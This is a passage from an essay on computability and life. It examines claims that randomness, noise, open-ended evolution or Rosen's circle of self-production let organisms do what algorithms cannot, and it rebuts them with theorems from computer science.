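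To explain why, he replaced the brain with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which engineers of the time used for solving equations. If asked for the value of π, an analyser gives a slightly inaccurate answer, which a digital computer cannot predict exactly. But the computer can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Turing thought an interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

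In this way, the computer reproduces the statistics of the answers without predicting each one. A convincing imitation over many questions would need more than a single list of odds, because a worn part that makes one answer too high will probably make the next too high as well. The computer can reproduce such patterns too, if the programmer knows them. But the game tests only outward behaviour, so success would not show that the computer is the same kind of thing as a nervous system.

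### The theorem of 1956

Adding coin flips to a computer does not let it solve any problem that an ordinary computer cannot, as long as some algorithm can calculate the coin's odds to any desired precision. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved this in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956).

The proof replaces chance with an exhaustive count. Suppose a machine flips a fair coin as it works and gives the right answer to every input with probability above one half. An ordinary machine can run the same program on every possible sequence of flips. It first tries all sequences of one flip for one step, then all sequences of two flips for two steps, and so on, recording what share of the sequences has led to each answer. These shares never fall, because a sequence that has produced an answer still produces it when more flips follow. Only the right answer's share can pass one half,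 and it eventually must. For example, if 480 of the 1,024 ten-flip sequences have given the answer 7, the ordinary machine continues. If 1,050 of the 2,048 eleven-flip sequences have given it, the machine stops and prints 7.

With a biased coin, the ordinary machine weights each sequence by its probability. If heads has probability *p*, a sequence of two heads and a tail has weight *p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*). The theorem requires computable odds because the machine has to calculate these weights.

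The result holds even if the random machine computes the whole function correctly in only one run in a thousand. Some opening series of flips must raise its chance of success above one half, and a programmer could build those flips into the program and count as before. Such a program exists even if nobody knows which flips to use. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) attributes the general theorem to the logician Gerald Sacks and argues that it answers the objection that random choices might let a computer compute things that deterministic machines cannot.

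The theorem does not limit how long the replacement takes. A program that uses 100 coin flips has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of results, so chance could still save a great deal of time. Turing recommended a random element for machines that learn, because learning is a search among many acceptable solutions. He illustrated random search with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Systematic search is faster in this example, because the only solution is 81, which a search counting up from 51 reaches on its 31st try, while random guesses with repeats take 149 tries on average. Random search does better when solutions are plentiful and a systematic search might begin in a long stretch without any.

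So chance does not let organisms compute functions that computers cannot. But the Nobles' main claim is that organisms harness chance for their own ends, and a theorem about which functions a machine can compute does not address this.

### A coin that would add power

A coin whose bias no algorithm can calculate is an exception, and *Using biased coins as oracles* shows how a machine could use one. Such a coin can be defined from a numbered list of all computer programs. Its probability of heads is a binary fraction *p* whose first digit is 1 if the first program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. The second digit depends in the same way on the second program, and so on. No algorithm can produce all these digits, because none can correctly determine for every program whether it stops.

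A machine with this coin can nevertheless estimate the digits by flipping it and counting heads. After *N* flips, the proportion of heads typically differs from *p* by no more than about 1/(2√*N*), so each further binary digit requires about four times as many flips. Ten digits take roughly 2.4 million flips, and twenty take 2.5 trillion. A billion flips a second since the Big Bang would give only about 43 digits. With unlimited flips, the machine could determine whether any given program stops, with as small a chance of error as desired.

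The extra power comes from the answers stored in the coin's bias, which the flips only read out. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) likewise notes that a bias can encode infinitely many bits but a machine can reach them only through the outcomes of flips. For a cell to benefit, some molecular probability would have to contain useful answers in its later digits and keep those digits steady. The chance that an ion channel opens changes with voltage and temperature, and an uncontrolled change of one part in a thousand would hide every binary digit after about the tenth.

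According to *Using biased coins as oracles*, a machine can gain power even from coins whose biases vary at random, if the average bias is a non-computable number. But that average has to stay exactly fixed, and nothing known about cells suggests that it would.

### Endless random sequences

If someone flips a fair coin forever, almost certainly no algorithm can generate the resulting sequence of heads and tails. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) explains that this is because computable sequences can be put in a numbered list and random ones cannot. The chance that the coin matches the first 11 digits of the first sequence on the list is 1 in 2,048. The chance that it matches the first 12 digits of the second is 1 in 4,096, and so on. These chances add up to 1 in 1,024, so the coin has at most that chance of matching any computable sequence forever. Requiring longer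 matches makes the total as small as anyone likes, so the true chance is zero.

If it lasted forever, a cell with truly random molecular events would produce a non-computable sequence, which no algorithm can do, but so would a laptop connected to a Geiger counter. Such a sequence also need not answer any question. Someone who used coin flips to guess which programs stop would be right half the time, and would have about one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of being right about all of the first hundred. Using the flips more cleverly doesn't help, because Sacks's theorem shows that for any non-computable function chosen in advance, the chance that an endless random sequence allows a machine to compute it is zero.

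*Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* also presents an algorithm that distinguishes a computable sequence from a fair coin with an arbitrarily small chance of error. A simple method is to run all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and check whether the first program reproduces the first 21 digits, the second program the first 22, and so on. If the sequence is computable, the program that generates it eventually passes the check. A real coin has less than one chance in a million of ever producing a match, so the search almost always runs forever. Pseudorandom sequences are computable, so they can pass for random ones only if whoever tests them has limited time.

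### When pseudorandom numbers can replace random ones

In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas calls randomness a small but important extension of the Turing machine, and adds that any computer can simulate it with pseudorandom numbers. Turing thought real randomness useful enough to insist on a random-number instruction in the Ferranti Mark I, a computer he helped design in 1951. He had written in 1950 that an observer cannot normally tell a machine with a random element from one whose choices depend on the digits of π.

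A simulation with a realistic running time gives nearly the same statistics whether it uses coin flips or a generator that cryptographers consider secure. The generator uses an algorithm to stretch a short, truly random *seed*, perhaps 256 coin flips, into a much longer sequence. It is secure if no program with a realistic running time can distinguish its output from coin flips noticeably better than by guessing. If simulated cells died in 10 per cent of runs with coin flips and 12 per cent with the generator, counting the deaths in 5,000 runs of each would usually reveal which source was which, so the generator would not be secure.

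Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a possible example, because finding the primes from their product seems hard for ordinary computers. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Whether P equals NP has been an open question since the 1970s.

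A related conjecture is that every fast algorithm that uses coin flips has a fast replacement that uses none. Computer scientists have proved this assuming that certain problems are hard enough for circuits of logic gates, but that assumption is also unproved. Testing whether a number is prime fits the conjecture. Fast tests in the 1970s used random choices, and in 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a reasonably fast one that used none.

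Pseudorandom numbers can fail if the seed is too short or becomes known. A pack of 52 cards has about 2<sup>226</sup> possible orders, so a shuffling program with a 64-bit seed can never produce most of them. Scientists often use faster generators that lack even the conditional guarantee of the cryptographic ones, and they rely on statistical tests to find faults. If these generators proved inadequate for simulating life, engineers could still use physical noise, which many processors already collect for cryptography.

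### Analogue networks and noise

Noble's second reason, the continuous variation of protein levels, depends on Siegelmann's results. In the 1990s she and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag studied networks of simple units that send one another numbers between 0 and 1. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds them, replacing a total below 0 with 0 and a total above 1 with 1. These networks can compute exactly what a Turing machine can if all the weights are ordinary fractions, but some can compute more if a weight can be any real number.

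The extra power comes from the same source as the biased coin's, an exact real number whose endless digits can store the answers to a problem that no algorithm solves. In simplified form, a network reads a weight such as 0.4731... by multiplying it by ten, which moves the 4 in front of the decimal point, then removing the 4 and multiplying again. Siegelmann also found that networks with fractional weights can compute more than a Turing machine if some units fire at random with exact real-valued probabilities, so that each of these units acts as a biased coin.

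Noise destroys these digits. A disturbance of one part in a million erases everything after about the sixth decimal place of the stored number. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, under mild conditions, a network with such noise can reliably do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Maass and Sontag then showed that common bell-shaped noise limits a network further, to reliably recognising only patterns that depend on the last few symbols of its input. Such a network cannot tell whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd number of 1s, which an ideal two-position switch can do by changing position at every 1.

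These results apply to fixed networks and inputs of any length, so they do not show that a brain or a chip is this limited over its lifetime. A real switch also fails eventually if its noise has no upper limit. But analogue systems need perfect precision to compute more than a Turing machine can, and noise makes that precision impossible.

Noble's two reasons therefore conflict. Continuous protein levels would make a cell super-Turing only if the cell held them exactly, and the chance variation he describes shows that it does not. Protein levels are also whole numbers, because they are counts of molecules. If a cell contains about 1,000 copies of a protein and the count typically varies by its square root, about 32, the cell can distinguish at most a few dozen levels, or about 5 bits of information.

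In *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World*, Longo (2017) argues that treating life as digital information hides its physical causes, because a computer's memory can encode objects of any number of dimensions as a single string of digits, whereas an organism exists in three. He uses this argument against the idea that DNA is a program, where it has some force, since knowing a gene's sequence does not tell a biologist where its protein will be. The argument is weaker as a limit on simulation, because a program that models a diffusing protein stores three coordinates in a row of memory but still uses them to calculate distances in three dimensions.

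In *Biological Hypercomputation*, Maldonado and Gómez-Cruz (2012) go further than Noble and claim that living systems "hypercompute", or compute in ways that no Turing machine can. They offer no theorem for this. Their best argument is that a Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, while an organism continually exchanges signals with its surroundings. Noble likewise calls organisms "interaction machines". But a robot's program also receives new sensor readings as it runs, and it responds to each by exact rules. If the surroundings supply something non-computable, the robot's sensors can receive it too.

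### Deterministic programs that nobody can predict

Programs can be unpredictable without any randomness. Suppose a forecasting program reads the text of any other program and predicts whether that program will print 0 or 1. A programmer who has the forecaster can write a second program that reconstructs its own text (a standard programming technique), runs the forecaster on that text, and prints the opposite of the prediction. The forecaster must either be wrong about the second program or never give an answer, even though every step is deterministic.

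A second forecaster could predict this contrarian by running the first forecaster and reversing its answer, but a programmer could write another contrarian to defeat that forecaster too. The contrarian is therefore unpredictable only to a particular forecaster, much as MacKay's person may be unable to accept a prediction that an onlooker finds correct. Turing similarly noted that someone who catches a machine with a question it must get wrong has beaten only that machine, not all machines at once.

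The halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop, is unsolvable for the same reason. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could use H to write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and therefore cannot exist.

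Strictly, this proof applies to machines with unlimited memory. Turing estimated that the computer at Manchester had about 10<sup>50,000</sup> possible states. If it ran for more steps than that without outside input, it would repeat a state and then loop forever. Someone who waited long enough could therefore tell whether any program on it would stop, but on real machines this can take too long to be practical.

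Some programs are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no shortcut to their result. If a forecaster needed only a thousand steps to predict what any program would print at its millionth step, another program could use it to predict its own output and still have time to print the opposite at step one million. So no forecaster that works for every program can always be much faster than running the program itself. This does not show which natural processes lack shortcuts. Astronomers, for example, can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead without following the Moon through every night.

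Turing also gave an example of a deterministic program that outsiders could not predict. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took one sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict a new one, though anyone who had the program could predict every reply. Failing to find rules in an organism's behaviour therefore does not show that there are none.

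*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines limits of this kind with chaos. For a chaotic system with Lyapunov exponent λ, the prediction horizon is (1/λ) log(δ/*C*ε), where ε is the starting error, δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate and *C* is a constant of the system. Ganguly argues that no algorithmic agent can work out its own horizon for every possible system, because it would have to check its forecasts from every starting state. The proof is only a sketch, and an agent that knows λ and *C* for one system can use the formula. The argument also doesn't show that a non-algorithmic agent would do better.

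### Azadi's attempt to base autonomy on undecidability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that unpredictability is a mark of autonomy. He calls a system autonomous if its internal states do not depend only on its current input, if those states help to generate its actions, and if it both senses and changes its surroundings. He then argues that any such system that can pursue arbitrary goals must be able to run every program, using its surroundings as the tape of a Turing machine. Some questions about its future are therefore undecidable, because an algorithm that could always tell whether the system would reach a given state could also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

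The definition is broad enough to include ordinary machines such as a robot vacuum cleaner, which stores a map, uses it to choose where to go next, detects walls and picks up dirt. The claim that autonomous systems can run every program also needs another assumption. In the proof, Azadi gives the agent whatever rules a universal Turing machine requires, but the definition requires only that the agent have some internal rules, and the vacuum cleaner's may be limited. The argument depends mostly on the requirement that the agent can achieve "arbitrary goals", which no bacterium obviously meets.

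The step from undecidability to irreducibility has other problems. Azadi defines a process as irreducible if, for almost every input, the shortest description of its output is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. No fixed deterministic program satisfies this for long runs, because the program is itself a short description of its output. Given the input, the result of running a 1,000-bit program for a million steps can be described with those 1,000 bits plus about 20 more for the number of steps, but the definition requires about a million bits. Azadi also describes the system's future as undecidable for individual starting states, which is the same mistake as calling the state of one cell at noon tomorrow uncomputable.

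Azadi's main example of irreducibility is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can run any program. This implies that some starting rows lead to behaviour that is hard to predict. Azadi's definition requires this of almost all starting rows, which Cook's proof doesn't show.

If these faults could be repaired, the theory would weaken the case against agency in computers. General-purpose computers are built to run arbitrary programs, so one with expandable memory, sensors and motors would meet the theory's conditions at least as clearly as a cell does. It would not need molecular noise, because the halting problem arises even for deterministic machines. Azadi himself describes development in organisms as following "deterministic yet irreducible rules".

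He nevertheless denies that AI systems can have real agency. He states this in a definition, citing the biologist Johannes Jaeger, rather than deriving it from his theorems. Under the same definition, an agent's actions cannot be listed in advance, and the agent builds constraints that direct energy into keeping itself running. These conditions come from separate arguments about living things, as does the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's claim that no algorithm can fully model an organism.

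## Formal arguments from self-production and from possibilities that cannot be listed

Two further arguments against agency in computers would be unaffected if physicists could predict every molecule in a cell. The first is that nobody can list in advance what living things may become or do, so no algorithm can cover every possibility. The second is that the parts of an organism produce one another in a circle that no algorithm can fully model. Either argument would support premise 4, that algorithms on silicon cannot supply what open-ended agency needs, without relying on premise 1.

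### Evolution and the space of possibilities

Physicists describe a system by its *phase space*, the set of all states it could be in. For seven balls on a billiard table, a state consists of 28 numbers, two for each ball's position and two for its momentum, and the edges of the table limit the positions. A physicist can deduce how the balls will move from the starting state, the edges and Newton's laws. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue that biologists can never do the same for evolution, because evolution keeps changing which variables matter.

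Their main example is the swim bladder. Water got into the lungs of some early fish, and a sac that held both air and water could then evolve into a swim bladder, which lets a fish hover without sinking or rising. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside one. Natural selection had favoured the bladder only for buoyancy, but it also provided a new habitat that opened new paths for evolution.

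Biologists call a feature that finds a new use in this way a *preadaptation*. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name all the preadaptations that might arise in humans alone over the next three million years, because nobody could name all the environments in which people might live, or know when the list was complete. In their view, the possibilities themselves are unknown in evolution, whereas a gambler rolling a die knows the six possible outcomes. Physicists can even account for particles that appear and vanish, because a new electron has the same properties as every other electron.

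They conclude that no law of the kind physicists use determines the course of evolution. The swim bladder makes the worm's way of life possible, or "enables" it, without causing it. Their conclusion does not cover organs that already exist, so a complete physical account of a working heart remains possible.

One objection is that fish, worms and bladders all consist of particles, whose phase space stays the same when a bladder evolves. Longo and colleagues answer that this space leaves out variables biologists need, such as buoyancy and other functions. That is a fair point about explanation, but a computer simulating the particles would not need a variable for buoyancy. Biologists could recognise the swim bladder in the output after it appeared, as they did in nature. The argument therefore sets a clearer limit on the laws biologists can write than on what an algorithm can reproduce.

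Longo and colleagues also point out that the universe is far too young for everything possible to have existed. A protein 200 amino acids long has 20<sup>200</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>260</sup>. If each of the universe's roughly 10<sup>80</sup> particles had made a new sequence every 5 × 10<sup>-44</sup> seconds (the Planck time) since the Big Bang, they would have made only about 10<sup>141</sup>. Making them all would take about 10<sup>119</sup> times the age of the universe. Longo and colleagues put this multiple at 10<sup>39</sup>, but either figure supports their point that most complex things will never exist and that history determines which ones do. The argument doesn't show that the possibilities themselves change. Cooling glass also settles into one of many arrangements without passing through the rest, and they accept that glass keeps a fixed phase space.

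### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman (2013) argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* that the possibilities cannot be listed, using the example of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, stab an assailant or wedge a door. Someone could also tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. Kauffman says that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. He concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses or, in general, find a new one.

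For evolution, the same thing only has to happen at the molecular level. If a protein in a bacterium happens to help in a new environment, and the bacterium's descendants inherit the change, natural selection can spread it. Kauffman defines a part's use or function as what it does to keep the whole organism in existence. A heart's function is therefore to pump blood, even though it also shakes the fluid in the sac around it.

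The uses of a screwdriver can be listed even though they have no natural order. English sentences have no natural order of meaning either, but a program can print every string of letters and spaces, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. "Open a tin of paint" has 19 characters, so it appears among the first 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> entries. Every use that anyone could describe in English appears somewhere in the list, but so do nonsense and false claims about screwdrivers, and the hard part is picking out the real uses.

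Kauffman's other premise, that the number of uses is indefinite, does not settle whether an algorithm could list them. Computer scientists can prove that no algorithm solves the halting problem because they can state exactly which programs count as stopping. Nobody has stated exactly what counts as a use of a screwdriver, so no theorem can show either that some algorithm lists the uses or that every algorithm fails. Kauffman's example of the next three million years of human evolution has a further problem, because any account of it with a limited level of detail would be a finite list, which some program could print. The difficulty is knowing which program, as with the state of one cell at noon tomorrow.

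Kauffman and his co-workers have since put the point in terms of set theory, the mathematics of well-defined collections. *The world is not a theorem* (2021) argued in its first version that affordances, the opportunities organisms may use to reach their goals, cannot be formalised mathematically, and that set theory cannot apply to them. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* counts set theory's failure to capture evolution's creativity among the limits of mathematics in biology.

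Yet *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) describes affordances using sets. Fetching, for example, is a set of triples, each made up of an animal, an object and an environment. If the set contains the triple of Rex, this stick and this park, then Rex can fetch this stick in this park. The logic can also distinguish a park where some dog can fetch some stick from a park where any dog can fetch any stick. So set theory can describe an affordance after someone has noticed it and decided which animals and objects to include, but it does not predict the next affordance, which is what the 2021 argument was about.

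### From screwdrivers to artificial intelligence

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) extend the argument to AI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argue that general intelligence requires improvisation. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with tape. This requires noticing properties of the cork, rag and tape that have little to do with their usual purposes. An algorithm works from what they call an *ontology*, an inventory of kinds of object, their properties and the operations allowed on them. They argue that the algorithm can deduce only what this inventory already implies.

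Roli and colleagues argue that the possible uses of an object cannot all be listed. An engine block, for example, can serve as a paperweight, a tractor's chassis, a rack for wine bottles or a hard edge for cracking coconuts, and none of these uses follows from another. A program that kept improving its estimates of how well engine blocks hold down paper would never discover that they can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not computable by a Turing machine, and that algorithms cannot achieve artificial general intelligence.

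Their own description of a planning program weakens this conclusion. They accept that the program could discover the coconut method if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. None of those facts is about opening coconuts with engine blocks. A use missing from the inventory can therefore still follow from general properties listed in it.

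Roli and colleagues would say that the real world always has more properties than the inventory lists. LEGO bricks fit together only in certain ways, so a program can work through the combinations, but sticky tape and a cutter remove those limits and leave no fixed list of parts. This is a good objection to a program that represents only whole bricks. A program that divided a standard eight-stud brick into one-millimetre cubes would need about 5,000 of them, and could represent about 10<sup>1,500</sup> ways of cutting some of them away. This program still would not represent how real plastic melts and bends, but a robot handling the real brick could find that out as a child would.

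Roli and colleagues deny that a robot's contact with the world helps enough. In their example, a robot has to open a coconut with an engine block as its only tool. By moving at random, it may find out that the block is hard and sharp, but it has no way of knowing that this matters and that shifting the block to the left does not. If success takes several steps, the early ones may give no sign of progress. The example shows that blind search is slow. With three steps and 100 options at each, the robot faces a million sequences, as would an animal with no better method. Roli and colleagues cite crows that solve difficult problems in several steps, so crows must have a better method, but the argument does not show that no algorithm could use it.

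They also argue that a program that learns categories from data finds correlations only among variables that someone defined for it, and only in pursuit of a measure of success that someone chose. The point about chosen goals is harder to answer than the point about variables, which applies to animals too. A human retina has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells of four main kinds, and this fixed set of inputs does not stop people from forming new ideas about what they see.

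*CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find new uses for objects. Under its instructions, a language model must give six uses for one part of an object, from a normal use to five levels of emergency use, and the conditions under which each would fail. The model may not introduce any property missing from the part's description. Roli and colleagues already accept that a system can derive uses from a given list of properties. To count against their argument, a system would have to discover the relevant property itself.

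### What a short rule can generate

A program can produce things that are not described in its rules. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. At every step, a live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other square is dead. Players found the *glider*, a pattern of five live squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In 1970 the programmer Bill Gosper's team found a pattern that sends out a new glider every 30 steps. Other enthusiasts worked out how to build a complete computer using gliders as signals. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) cites the game as a system that could compute whatever a Turing machine can, given unlimited space and time.

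Even the Game of Life, whose rules fit in one sentence, has possibilities that no algorithm can list. Some starting patterns with a finite number of live squares eventually die out completely. A program can list these by running all finite patterns in turn, a few steps at a time, and printing each one that disappears. If another program could list the finite patterns that never die out, anyone could learn the fate of any finite pattern by running both programs until it appeared on one of the lists. But some patterns act as computers that erase themselves when their program stops, so the two lists together would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Therefore, no program can list the patterns that never die out.

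So a system may have possibilities that cannot be listed and still be an algorithm. This result strictly requires an unlimited grid. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that every proof of undecidability in physics likewise relies on something infinite, and that nobody has shown whether the results apply to physical systems in nature. Organisms have finite bodies and lives, so anyone applying such a theorem to them has to explain what corresponds to the unlimited grid.

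Roli and colleagues do not count patterns such as gliders as real novelty, because they hold that whatever a program does was at least implicit in its rules. By that standard, the swim bladder might not be new either. If particles follow fixed laws, then those laws, together with the early state of the Earth, its surroundings and any chance events, imply the bladder just as the game's rules and a starting pattern imply a glider. Roli and colleagues can reply that nature has no such complete set of rules, but they would need a separate argument for that claim, because the difference between organisms and programs depends on it.

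Producing something new does not require a list of the possibilities either. A novelist cannot list every sentence she might write, but she can still write new ones. A program that combines patterns, tests the results and keeps the useful ones can also work without such a list. Experiments have tested how much novelty artificial systems produce in this way.

### Small worlds and the problem of relevance

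In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues move the argument from finding new uses to deciding what matters. They borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a *small world* every problem is well defined, as in chess, where the rules specify each position, move and result. In a *large world* cues are scarce and ambiguous, and nobody has defined the problem. They argue that algorithms always operate in small worlds, whereas organisms live in a large one and must first work out what is relevant.

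Which properties of an environment are relevant depends on the organism. At the scale of a tiny paramecium, water is like thick syrup, and the paramecium has to drill its way through. A porpoise is large enough that the thickness of water matters very little, and its smooth shape and flippers suit the flow around a large body. A complete physical description of the water would not show which of its properties an animal should attend to.

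Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can solve this problem in general, because the attempt leads to an infinite regress. To search for a solution, a program needs a *search space*, the set of options it will consider. If it also has to choose the search space, it must search for one, and that search needs a search space of its own, and so on. They add that the features relevant in different situations share no single property that a program could look for.

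Jaeger and colleagues' account of bacteria suggests how the regress stops. A bacterium swims up a gradient of nutrients and away from toxins by what they call an evolved automatism. Its ancestors' successes and failures have built the relevance of sugar into its responses, so it does not work this out itself. A designer or a training process can also give a program fixed starting responses. If the regress ruled out relevance for every system that begins with fixed responses, it would rule it out for bacteria, which Jaeger and colleagues count among the organisms that have it.

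They have a better answer, which also applies to the argument about uses. A use exists only relative to an organism's goals. An engine block is hard even if nobody is around, but it is useful for opening coconuts only if someone wants them open. A program could list every physical effect of an engine block without listing a single use, because nothing matters to the program. An organism's goals, abilities and opportunities also change one another. A bacterium that meets food and poison together has to balance feeding against avoiding the poison, and the direction it swims changes the opportunities it has next.

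This makes a list of uses incomplete without a list of goals, but it does not make uses uncomputable. If an object's usefulness depends on both the object and the goal, an algorithm can take both as inputs. It can also change its goals as a result of what it has done. Jaeger and colleagues would object that those goals, or the rules for changing them, came from a designer and are therefore not the program's own. On their account, an organism's goals are its own because it has to keep producing itself or die. The argument then depends on self-production, and no longer on whether anyone can list the possibilities.

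### Rosen's circle of production

From the 1950s, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen tried to state mathematically what is special about self-production. He began with Aristotle's distinction between a thing's *material cause*, which is what it is made of, and its *efficient cause*, which is what makes it. For a statue, these are the marble and the sculptor. In a cell, an enzyme is an efficient cause because it turns one molecule into another and remains unchanged itself. But enzymes wear out, so something must make new ones, and whatever makes them must be replaced too.

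Rosen's *metabolism-repair system*, or (M,R)-system, represents this with three mappings. A mapping is a rule that assigns an output to each input, and H(X,Y) is the set of allowed mappings from X to Y.

| Mapping | Input | Output | Rough counterpart in a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism, *f*: A → B | raw materials | products | enzymes that turn food into the cell's materials |
| Repair, Φ: B → H(A,B) | products | a new *f* | the machinery that makes new enzymes |
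| Replication, β: H(A,B) → H(B,H(A,B)) | *f* | a new Φ | whatever renews that machinery |

Rosen uses "repair" to mean replacing enzymes and "replication" to mean renewing the machinery that replaces them, not copying DNA or dividing the cell.

Something must also make β. If that takes a fourth mapping, then something must make that one as well, and the series never ends. Rosen's solution was to let one of the cell's own products, *b*, serve as β. Any repair mapping Φ, given *b* as its input, produces some metabolism *f*. If no two allowed repair mappings produce the same *f* from *b*, then *f* identifies the repair mapping it came from. β has to work backwards from *f* to Φ, and *b* determines how. The circle is then complete, because *f* makes *b*, *b* acts as β and makes Φ, and Φ makes *f*.

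The condition on *b* is demanding. If there are three possible products and four possible metabolisms, a repair mapping assigns one of the four metabolisms to each product, which gives 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64, conceivable repair mappings. For any given *f*, 16 of these mappings produce *f* from *b*. Rosen's construction works only if the cell's organisation rules out at least 15 of the 16 for each *f*. Whether real cells meet this condition is a biochemical question that can't be settled by the mathematics alone.

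Rosen called a system *closed to efficient causation* if it produces all its own efficient causes in this way. Such a system still takes in food and energy. A candle flame also takes in fuel and keeps its shape for a while, but it is not closed in Rosen's sense because it does not make its own wick.

### Why Rosen thought the circle was not computable

Rosen called a system a *mechanism* if a computer can simulate every model of it. In *Life Itself* (1991), he argued that every mechanism has a largest model, which contains all the others, and that a modeller can build it by describing the mechanism's smallest parts separately and adding the descriptions together. The parts of an (M,R)-system cannot be described separately, because what *f* does depends on Φ, which depends on *b*, which depends on *f*. He concluded that an (M,R)-system has no largest model and is not a mechanism, so at least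 one of its models must be non-computable.

Many accounts overstate this conclusion. As Roli and colleagues explain, Rosen argued that no single computable model could include everything an organism does. He did not deny that a computer could simulate some or even most of it. Roli and colleagues compare this to the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that an algorithm can list the axioms. A mathematician can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the larger set will still leave other true statements unprovable.

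The comparison with Gödel does not show that organisms are beyond algorithms. His theorem limits what a formal theory can prove about a system, but a computer can run a system exactly even if no theory settles every question about it. In the Game of Life, for example, no algorithm can determine the fate of every pattern, yet a computer with enough memory can run any pattern for any number of steps. Gödel also constructed a specific statement that the axioms could not prove, but neither Roli and colleagues nor Jaeger and colleagues identify a specific, exactly defined behaviour of an organism that no algorithm could produce.

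Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that if Rosen was right, organisms are a counterexample to the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute every physical process. The original thesis is only that Turing machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure that a person could follow without insight. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that nobody can prove even this narrower thesis, because "procedure" is an informal idea. But every general model of computation so far has turned out to have the same power.

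Other biologists have extended Rosen's conclusion to autopoietic systems, the cells and other self-producing systems that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described in the 1970s. In *Towards Autopoietic Computing*, Briscoe and Dini (2010) report the claim of Juan-Carlos Letelier and colleagues that autopoietic systems are (M,R)-systems and therefore not computable. They argue that a circular system keeps creating new states, with no upper limit on how many it may need. But although a Turing machine must have a finite table of rules, its tape can hold an unlimited number of different arrangements of symbols, so a program that counts upwards forever also creates new states without limit.

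Briscoe and Dini also describe a dispute over an early simulation of autopoiesis, in which simulated molecules on a grid formed and maintained a closed boundary. Researchers who later rewrote the program found that the original had relied on an undocumented rule, which kept loose molecules near the boundary free to repair breaks by stopping them from bonding with one another. Letelier and colleagues took the failure of the published rules as a sign that autopoiesis is not computable. That inference is weak, because the missing rule was itself part of a computer program. The failure shows that the published description was incomplete and that the simulated boundary does not last without the rule.

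### The dispute over the proof

Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that Rosen's proof was wrong, partly because he had not properly defined some of its central terms. A. H. Louie, a mathematical biologist who had studied under Rosen, replied in 2007 that they had used the wrong definition of a mechanism and that this made their criticism worthless. He defended the claim that a living system must have non-computable models. Chu and Ho responded with further objections, including that Rosen had assumed without justification that dividing a mechanism into parts and building it up from parts are exact opposites, so that a modeller always gets back the same model.

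Louie could be right about the definition without having shown that computers cannot reproduce an (M,R)-system. If Rosen's definitions imply that no mechanism can contain a circle of efficient causes, then an (M,R)-system is not a mechanism in his sense. Louie would still have to show that every algorithm is limited to mechanisms in that sense. A direct test is to try to write the circle as an algorithm.

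Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart did so in 2009, using the lambda-calculus. Alonzo Church devised this notation in the 1930s, and it can express exactly the functions that a Turing machine can compute. In its basic form everything is a function, and a function can take any function as input, including itself. This allows solutions to equations that define something in terms of itself.

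For any function *F*, the lambda-calculus contains an expression *X* that equals *F*(*X*). Let *W* be the function that applies its input to itself and then applies *F* to the result. Then *W*(*W*) equals *F*(*W*(*W*)), so *W*(*W*) is the required *X*. The same method solves several equations at once, including three in which *f*, Φ and *b* each produce another of the three.

A programmer can write a toy version in many ordinary languages, with a function *f* that returns *b* whatever its input, *b* returning Φ, and Φ returning *f*. The program runs without difficulty, even though each of its functions is the output of another, which is the kind of circle that was supposed to cause the trouble.

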